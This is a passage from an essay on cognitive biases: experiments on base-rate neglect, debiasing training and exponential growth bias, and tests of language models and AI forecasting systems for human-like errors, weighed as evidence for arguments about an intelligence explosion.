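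A companion paper, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, reports that a single model of this kind explains ten known features of anchoring. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), published with commentaries from other researchers, extended the approach to human cognition in general. A theorist who is free to choose the penalties in such a model can make almost any error look optimal. The bus experiments avoid some of this risk because the researchers set the penalties that participants faced, but they provide little evidence about biases that have no obvious connection with effort.

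### Probabilities and frequencies

Some errors may come from the way experimenters present a problem. The best-known example concerns a medical test. One percent of women of a certain age who attend routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? By Bayes' rule, the answer is

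0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percent. In an earlier study of a problem like this, 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70 and 80 percent. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect, because people seem to ignore how rare the disease is.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, presented the same information as counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that the human mind evolved to learn from counts of events, whereas percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. They compared the mind to a pocket calculator, which can multiply but produces nonsense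 if someone enters binary numbers.

They gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student attempted every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with frequencies. The researchers counted a solution as Bayesian only if the answer was right and the student's written notes showed a valid method. Each problem also had a short version, which supplied some intermediate results.

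| Version of the problem | Bayesian solutions with probabilities | Bayesian solutions with frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 46% |
| Short | 28% | 50% |

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians also benefited, reaching the Bayesian answer 46 percent of the time on diagnostic problems stated in frequencies.

Even with natural frequencies, at least half of the students' solutions failed. Later studies found lower success rates. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs put the average at 24 percent with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities.

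It is also unclear why frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that frequencies make the arithmetic easier, since the solver needs only to add 8 and 95 and then divide 8 by the sum. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the easier arithmetic, regardless of whether the mind evolved to handle frequencies.

Base-rate neglect is a better example for the argument from human error than the Wason task, because turning three percentages into counts takes only a few multiplications. A mind that did this automatically would make fewer mistakes with little extra computation. But people can learn to do it with pencil and paper, and a researcher with statistical software need not do it at all. The error may well reveal a weakness in human design that does little harm to science.

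### Biases and intelligence

If biases came mainly from limited mental capacity, people with more capacity should show less bias. In seven studies published in 2008, Stanovich and West found that many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included anchoring, base-rate neglect, framing effects and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it.

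Other errors did become less common as ability rose. They included belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows, and the typical mistake on the Wason task. Yudkowsky's main example at Jane Street is thus an error that more able people make less often, even though their brains have the same basic design as everyone else's.

Some biases may fail to shrink with greater intelligence only because of how psychologists measure them, so they may support Yudkowsky less than they first appear to. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many of these biases are nearly independent of intelligence in between-subjects experiments, where each person sees only one version of a problem. In a framing experiment of this type, one group might read that 90 percent of patients survive an operation and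 another that 10 percent die. Because nobody sees both descriptions, even a very able participant has no reason to suspect that the wording matters. People may be able to avoid the error but not notice that they need to.

People can more easily notice when they are at risk of myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's existing opinions, because they can know that they hold an opinion. Stanovich's group nevertheless found that this bias was virtually independent of intelligence. They compared students of higher and lower ability on 15 policy questions that produced the bias, and the abler students did not show less of it on any question. Myside bias is more troubling for science than anchoring is, since researchers often have to judge evidence about their own theories.

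These findings also pose some difficulty for the resource-rational account. If people with higher cognitive ability can adjust their estimates more easily, they should anchor less, but Stanovich and West found no such relationship. Defenders of the account could reply that intelligence tests do not measure the time or effort each step of adjustment takes, or that abler people take fewer steps because they have better uses for their time. Both replies are possible, but neither follows from the bus experiments.

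Bias is not independent of cognitive ability on every measure. University students vary less in ability than the population does, which tends to hide correlations. Burgoyne (2021) notes in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that measures of rationality correlate positively in several studies with measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This research does not support a single explanation of bias. Greater ability seems to help with some errors, while others persist because people don't notice them or don't want to correct them. No single change of design would therefore obviously remove all of the hundred failures that Yudkowsky mentioned.

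### Biases and life outcomes

Hanson doubted that biases do people much harm in practice. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) provided some of the most direct evidence on this in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*. They gave 360 people from the Pittsburgh area laboratory tasks that measured, among other things, overconfidence and resistance to framing effects and sunk costs. They also asked which of 41 bad outcomes, ranging from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn, each person had experienced. The score took into account whether the person could have experienced each outcome, since, for example, only someone who has booked a flight can miss it.

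People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background. This is evidence against Hanson's claim. It suggests that the tasks measure something that matters outside the laboratory and that intelligence tests don't fully measure.

The link is modest, however. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015), a later analysis of the same data, split the participants into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half. The better half were less likely to report 33 of the 41 outcomes, but on average the outcomes were only 7.5 percent less likely in that group. Two outcomes, running up over $5,000 in credit card debt and getting lost while driving, were significantly more common among the better decision-makers. Age predicted the overall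 number of bad outcomes more strongly than decision-making did.

The study cannot show how much of the link is causal. Poorer people had much lower scores on the tasks, and they also face harder choices and have less money to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The researchers adjusted for social status but measured it only indirectly, through the organisations that helped recruit participants. Participants also reported their own misfortunes, and some may have forgotten or concealed them.

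Decision-making competence seems to be a lasting trait. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* compared the same people's scores at 19 and 30 and found a correlation even after controlling for cognitive ability. But a review, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that the trait reflects motivation, experience and the ability to manage one's emotions as well as freedom from bias. For example, a person who avoids eviction may have fewer biases, or may just be more careful about paying the rent. Neither would be much evidence of how fast an unbiased mind could do AI research.

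### What training can achieve

Training studies provide better evidence about cause because researchers can compare trained people with similar untrained people. In *Debiasing Decisions: Improved Decision Making With a Single Training Intervention* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people play a computer game or watch a video that taught them about several biases, including anchoring. The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent on both occasions. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered.

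These percentages describe scores on tests of bias. Someone who makes a third fewer errors on such a test does not necessarily make decisions that are a third better, particularly if most decisions depend more on knowledge than on avoiding bias.

The Good Judgment Project measured how accurately people forecast real events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. It was one of five university-based teams that competed in forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which the project randomly assigned some of its forecasters to less than an hour of training on common biases, averaging independent estimates, and the outside view. In the first year, some forecasters instead learned to work through best and worst cases and to question their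 assumptions.

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Trained forecasters did better in all four years, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tournament used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes of a question and ranges from 0 to 2. A 10 percent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. For a forecaster who answered only yes-or-no questions and always gave the same probability to the outcome that happened, this means raising that probability from about 68 to 70 percent. That is a good improvement for an hour of training, but it would not make an average forecaster outstanding.

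Some of the gain may have come from extra work rather than better reasoning. In the first year, trained forecasters updated their forecasts more often, and those who updated more often were more accurate. The comparison also leaves out anyone who answered 30 or fewer questions in a year, so it would be misleading if training affected who kept answering.

The researchers tried to find out which lessons helped most. In the fourth year, forecasts that people explained by comparison with similar cases were more accurate than average. Those they explained by looking back at earlier mistakes were less accurate, probably because people mostly review their mistakes after doing badly. Reviewing mistakes could well be useful despite this result. Training, practice and measures of ability and motivation together accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the variation in accuracy.

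Forecasters improved with training, but they also improved when they worked in teams and when the project grouped the most accurate people together, according to a study of the tournament's first two years (Mellers et al., 2014). Institutions can therefore reduce some of the damage from bias without altering people's brains.

The forecasters who gained about 10 percent from an hour of training still had biases and human brains, so their result sets no upper limit on what a mind of a different design might achieve. It is not evidence that the gain would be large, either. Estimating the gain from removing biases altogether would require extrapolating well beyond anything psychologists have tried, and from political forecasting to AI research, which also involves inventing methods, writing code and waiting for experiments to finish.

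One field experiment comes closer to scientific reasoning because it concerned how people test a hypothesis. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), 290 graduate students on three professional programmes took one training session against confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. Because of the timetable, some took it before working on a business case for their course and others took it afterwards. The researchers had modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. They did not tell the students the case was part of a study.

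Students who had already been trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggested that they had made less effort to find support for it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that they also chose the best solution more often, so the training had not simply made them distrust the obvious answer. The article adds that this is a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it in other areas. The students also had a prepared case with a known best answer, whereas scientists have to work out for themselves which hypotheses to consider and what evidence to collect. None of these studies measured whether people trained to avoid bias make more discoveries.

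## Tests of AI systems for human biases

The argument from human error also depends on the premise that engineers can build machines without human biases. Hanson predicted that very smart AI would still have many of them. Neither side had much to test in 2011, but researchers can now give language models almost the same problems that psychologists give to people.

### How the tests work

Most tests compare a model's answers to two versions of a question, a biased one and a neutral one called the control. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example for anchoring. In the control, the model chooses an allocation level for some purpose. In the biased version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The model is anchoring if that number raises its answers.

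A language model chooses its words partly at random, so researchers ask each version of a question several times and compare the averages. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked every question ten times and divided the change in the average answer by the distance between the lowest and highest options. If the average rises from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-option scale, the score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2. The score is positive if the model's answers move in the same direction as people's answers do, and negative if they move the other way.

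Famous problems make poor tests because the answers may be in a model's training text. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev for the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. It chose the correct answer, the job alone, in all 500 attempts at the original problem and in none of 500 attempts at an edited version. Swapping the order of the options never changed its choice. Jev had probably learned the famous problem but not the rule behind it.

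To guard against a model answering from memory, researchers can write new problems, as Jhang (2026) did for several biases in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. They can also replace real names with invented ones.

### Early results

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on classic problems from cognitive psychology. The model made several human-like errors, including the conjunction fallacy, but *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in it.

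Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested OpenAI's models on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. As the models grew, they made more of these human-like errors, but the later ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their reasoning. This reversal is a reason not to extrapolate from any one set of models.

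In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the early models' wrong answers were unrelated to any known human bias. GPT-3.5 showed human biases more often than any other model, but in only 21.7 percent of its answers.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the differences between older and newer models depended on the type of question. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, newer models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Research depends more on beliefs than on preferences about gambles, so this pattern is fairly favourable to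 the premise that machines can avoid the biases that matter for research.

### Errors in recent models

Kraishan tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kraishan sent the models 12,350 requests in total.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
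|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing effect | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

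Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. A score of 0.16 would move the answer by about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. The framing effect was the opposite of the human one, but the models still gave different answers when only the wording changed. Loss aversion has the largest negative score, but this may not reflect an error, because a model that maximised its expected winnings would get a similar result. The tests used only five questions per bias, and only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after a correction for running several tests.

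Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that base-rate neglect had almost disappeared. On 20 new scenarios similar to the breast cancer problem, every model came close to the answer from Bayes' rule, even when the figures were percentages, the format people find harder. Presentation still affected at least one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose answers to four problems were off by an average of 30 percentage points when Jhang put the numbers in a story.

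Jhang's anchoring results are harder to interpret. Jhang asked models to estimate 50 factual quantities after showing them a number that supposedly came from a random number generator. Qwen3-8B's estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 hardly moved. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini had memorized too many of the answers for this to be a good test of anchoring. Kraishan tested management decisions, which had no answer to memorize, and this may be why anchoring appeared there.

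*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the Wason task in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate than a human comparison group in every case except ChatGPT in Russian, but the puzzle is widely reprinted and may have been in their training data. The same study found human-like availability errors when the models judged how common words are, whereas Kraishan found no reliable availability bias. One test of a bias is not enough to show whether a model has it.

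Some errors differ from the familiar human ones. Jhang found a reverse hindsight bias in GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When told the outcome and asked to set it aside, the models gave it a slightly lower probability than when they did not know it. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral broke the conjunction rule in at most 10 percent of cases. But in 27 to 47 percent of cases on another test, their probabilities moved the wrong way as the evidence became stronger, an error that would be more serious in a scientist than most textbook biases.

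A rational mind's probabilities should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 70 percent chance that a source is careful, a 90 percent chance that the source's report is true if the source is careful, and a 50 percent chance if the source is careless. Its overall probability that the report is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for such probabilities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. Over 90 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

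Engineers have already built machines that lack particular human biases, but none that is free of systematic error.

### Sources of machine bias

Hanson's prediction is about very smart AI, so why current models make errors matters more than how many they make. A model might err because it imitates biased human text, because it learned to please people during later training, or because it takes shortcuts when its computing power is limited.

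Language models first learn from human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of good answers. To find out which stage influences bias more, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two small open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This fits the idea that models pick up biases from human writing, but doesn't prove it, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

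Biases that come from imitation give Hanson's prediction little support, because better data or further training could remove them. The latest models hardly show base-rate neglect, which is common among people. Imitation fits Hanson's broader emphasis on content, though, because a machine that gets its knowledge from people is likely to pick up some of their mistakes.

Later training can also create biases. Developers often reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer a hopeful or confident answer to an accurate one. Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the probability that a plan or project would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. These should add up to 100 percent, but GPT-5.4's total averaged 110 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's about 92. Cho and Koshiyama also compared versions of Qwen and Llama models from before and after this later training. The training lowered the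 total in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points.

Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100 optimism, but overrating failure would raise the total as much as overrating success. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that later training changes the bias, but weaker evidence that a taste for good news causes it. The two models they checked also gave nearly the same estimates when the question was about "you" or "your friend" as when it was about a stranger. One might expect a larger difference if the models were flattering the user. Developers could probably train such a bias away, but customers may go on preferring confident answers, in which case very smart AI could keep the bias for commercial reasons.

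Limits on computation would support Hanson most directly, because every mind has them. If a model errs because it stops reasoning too soon, more reasoning should reduce the error, as a higher penalty for mistakes did in the bus experiments. Kraishan found no reliable reduction in any of four reasoning models, but the test was narrow. GPT-5.1 produced only about 117 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) at every setting above zero. Token use varied far more among Potash's models. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

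The size of the network may limit a model's rationality, as thinking time may. Bini and colleagues found that larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs than smaller ones of the same generation. Still, training seems to explain the biases in these tests better than a shortage of thinking time does, so the tests are weak evidence for a prediction about every very smart AI. Testing Hanson's argument that a good mind needs short cuts would require problems too large for any computer to work through in full.

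### Forecasting real events

Bias tests mostly use invented problems, whereas forecasting tournaments score predictions of real events. The best-known forecasting benchmark for AI, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Forecasters would get about these scores if they always gave the actual outcome 68 percent and 72 percent, respectively.

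By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so answering them depends more on judgement than on looking up data.

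Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the benchmark compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of its 2025 announcement, however, pointed out that the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member, so comparing it with a single model is unfair to the model. This applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

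Prediction markets further complicate the comparison because ForecastBench supplies the current market price on market questions, and an entrant can do well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The models chose the same favourite in 92 percent of matches, and again none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

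Live tournaments also show rapid improvement. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still beat the bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025, by a margin far too large to be chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put the professionals ahead and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

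The Cup does not prove that AI now forecasts better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters AI systems in these tournaments. Luck can play a large part in one tournament, although it is a less convincing explanation for three of the top five places than for a single win.

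There is less evidence that AI systems are well calibrated. Two forecasters with equal Brier scores may still differ in how overconfident they are. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident. Most would have scored better by giving every question the base rate. Today's forecasting systems are much more accurate, but *Telling the Future* notes that they are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Good calibration over a few months might not carry over to distant, vaguely defined events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats as an open question whether such calibration would extend to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

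### From forecasting to research

So far, the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. One might expect them to do far better if freedom from bias made a mind immensely better at reaching the truth, as Sotala suggested it might. Their results are only weak evidence against Sotala, because many events depend partly on chance and no forecaster could predict them much better than the best people do. The institute also thinks AI systems may yet surpass superforecasters on ForecastBench.

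The AI systems' success may have little to do with unbiased thinking. Telling the Future rates their judgement as generally worse than people's and attributes their success to speed, because a system can do in half an hour research that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. A system this fast can look up how often similar events have happened instead of relying on a hunch. This advantage comes from computing power and access to information, which Hanson thought mattered more than architecture.

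Research also requires abilities that these tournaments don't measure. Forecasters receive ready-made questions, each with a fixed set of answers and a date when the result will be known. A superforecaster with no training in chemistry might predict very well whether a regulator will approve a new drug, but could not have designed the drug.

Choosing an experiment involves a different kind of forecasting. A researcher deciding between two ways of training a model has to predict what would happen under each, and will often try only one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were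 still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

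## Experiments on growth, chains of events and plans

Anyone who forecasts an intelligence explosion has to judge compound growth, imagine minds unlike human ones, combine the probabilities of several events and guess how long research will take. Psychologists have found systematic errors in all these tasks. The errors about growth and unfamiliar minds mostly support the underestimation argument, and those about chains of events, detailed stories and plans mostly support the biased-forecaster argument. The experiments were about pollution, loans, epidemics, marbles and student essays, so applying their results to AI requires further argument.

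### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose a measure of AI ability rises from 30 to 60 in four months. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 480 a year after it reached 60. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 30 points every four months will predict only 150. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to make predictions closer to this straight-line forecast than to the true curve.

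The first published experiment on this error seems to be in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), by psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148, and asked for its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would bring the index to about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

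Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe such answers with a model in which people seem to apply a constant growth factor that is much too small. If the true factor is e^b, they apply roughly e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index b is 1, so a person with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and predicts about 400. Giving people more data points did not improve their answers.

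People extrapolate exponential change more accurately when the numbers fall than when they rise. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that the error shrank considerably with decreasing series, and about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers extrapolated them correctly. Forecasters can state AI progress as the rising amount of work that a dollar buys or as the falling cost of a fixed amount of work.

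People make the same error with money. A 1983 survey of American households asked how much a buyer would repay in total for $1,000 of furniture bought in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate those payments implied. Someone who said $1,200 might call that 20 percent. The correct rate is about 35 percent, because the buyer pays off part of the loan each month and owes only about half of the $1,000 on average. Stango and Zinman found in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that fewer than 1 percent of people gave a rate that matched their own payments, and that over 99 percent of the errors were too low. Even against the simpler calculation that gives 20 percent in this example, 3,066 people were too low and only 240 too high.

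This quiz tests knowledge of loans as well as intuition about growth. In a later article, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman argued that people make this mistake, and also underestimate how much savings will grow, because they treat curves as straight lines. Households with more of the bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. This is some evidence that the error matters outside the laboratory, though the comparison cannot prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

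People's estimates of exponential growth depend strongly on how the growth is described. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all of them Swiss university students, about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some learned the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time. All had to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be in 30 days.

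| Growth | True answer | Median answer, given the growth rate | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |

When the growth was faster, 90 percent of the participants who saw a growth rate answered too low, compared with 67 percent of those who saw a doubling time. Forecasters often state AI progress in doubling times, so their readers may already avoid part of the error. Knowing about the bias was not enough to avoid it. More than four fifths of the participants thought most of the others had answered too low, yet most of them did so themselves when the growth was fast.

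The students had even more trouble with a change in the growth rate. When asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from 26 to 9 percent a day, they underestimated the number by more than their answers to the simpler questions would suggest. Feedback in an intelligence explosion would instead raise the growth rate. If a quantity doubled in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, it would grow without limit within 24 months. A forecaster who assumed a constant 12-month doubling time would expect it to grow only fourfold in that period. Schonger and Sele did not test this kind of growth, but people who struggle with a constant doubling time would probably find a shrinking one harder.

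A short warning can reduce the bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in late March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. In one, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the early days and too low for the later ones, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In another, a three-sentence warning about this mistake made people's guesses curve upwards more.

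In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. One group answered straight away. The other first estimated the number at four intermediate dates, three days apart, and its final predictions were 173 percent higher. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were readier to learn because the epidemic threatened them personally. Most people may not feel that kind of threat when they think about AI.

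Charts affect the error too. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. The error was smaller among people who knew more mathematics and on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that people made more errors when describing a graph with a logarithmic scale, but that an ordinary scale misled them when they predicted future growth. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so their readers may underestimate future growth less than people in the other experiments did.

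### When growth slows down

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this error central to his case for rapid progress in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technical progress compounds, but that most people take an "intuitive linear view" and expect change to continue at today's rate. He calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He often illustrates the mistake with the Human Genome Project. About halfway through, scientists had sequenced roughly 1 percent of the genome, and critics expected the project to take centuries. It finished on time, because 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent.

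Sceptics reply that growth curves often flatten. Even Schonger and Sele note that most or all processes described as exponential eventually run into limits, and that a logistic curve may fit them better in the long run. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then levels off below a ceiling. The table continues the earlier example with two different ceilings.

| Months since first reading | Steady doubling | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 240 | Logistic, ceiling 120 |
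|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 8 | 120 | 90 | 105 | 90 |
| 12 | 240 | 120 | 155 | 108 |
| 16 | 480 | 150 | 194 | 116 |

All four curves have the same first two readings. With a ceiling of 240, the biased forecast of 150 is much closer to the outcome than the "corrected" forecast of 480, and with a ceiling of 120 even the straight line is too high. A forecaster who corrects for exponential growth bias can therefore predict too much growth, because the correction fixes an arithmetic error but doesn't establish whether the growth will continue.

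For example, the epidemic in the study by Lammers and colleagues would have grown 32-fold in 15 days if cases had doubled every three days. Confirmed US cases rose about ninefold between 23 March and 7 April 2020, as people stayed at home and the spread slowed. Someone who had completely overcome the bias but had not expected the slowdown would have predicted more than three times the actual number of cases.

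The same doubt affects the 1975 experiment. Wagenaar and Sagaria counted 22,000 as the correct answer, but five readings of a pollution index do not show that pollution will keep multiplying for five more years. Some participants may have sensibly expected it to slow. Such an expectation cannot explain the Swiss students' answers, because they were told how fast cases would grow.

Kurzweil answers that each technology levels off, but a new one then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The history of computing fits this well. But a successor may not always be ready in time, and Thorstad's figures on semiconductors suggest that each doubling can require far more research than the last.

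None of these experiments asked people about AI. To test for the bias in AI forecasts, a researcher could give forecasters a problem like the one about the epidemic and check whether those who do worst also expect the slowest AI progress. Low forecasts alone would not show the bias, because someone who doesn't know about the money going into AI might also underestimate it. The bias is probably more common among the general public than among specialists, who can calculate the growth in a spreadsheet. Specialists are more likely to misjudge whether and when the growth rate will change.

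### Judging other minds by human standards

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked students about God to study how people think about a mind that is supposed to be quite unlike their own. On questionnaires, most students agreed that God can attend to many things at once and need not be in any particular place. But when the students retold short stories about God, they often added human limits. For example, after reading that God helped two people in different places at the same time, many remembered God dealing with one before turning to the other.

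People can thus hold a belief about an unusual mind but not use it when they reason about what that mind does. Someone might know that an AI system can run as thousands of copies, yet still picture a single clever scientist and so underestimate how much research it could do. However, the experiment tested memory for religious stories, so it provides only indirect support for claims about AI forecasts.

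Human-centred judgement can also lead people to expect too much of machines. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's own statements into questions. Some users thought it understood them. A forecaster may make the same mistake by assuming that a machine that uses language fluently has the other abilities of a person who talks that way.

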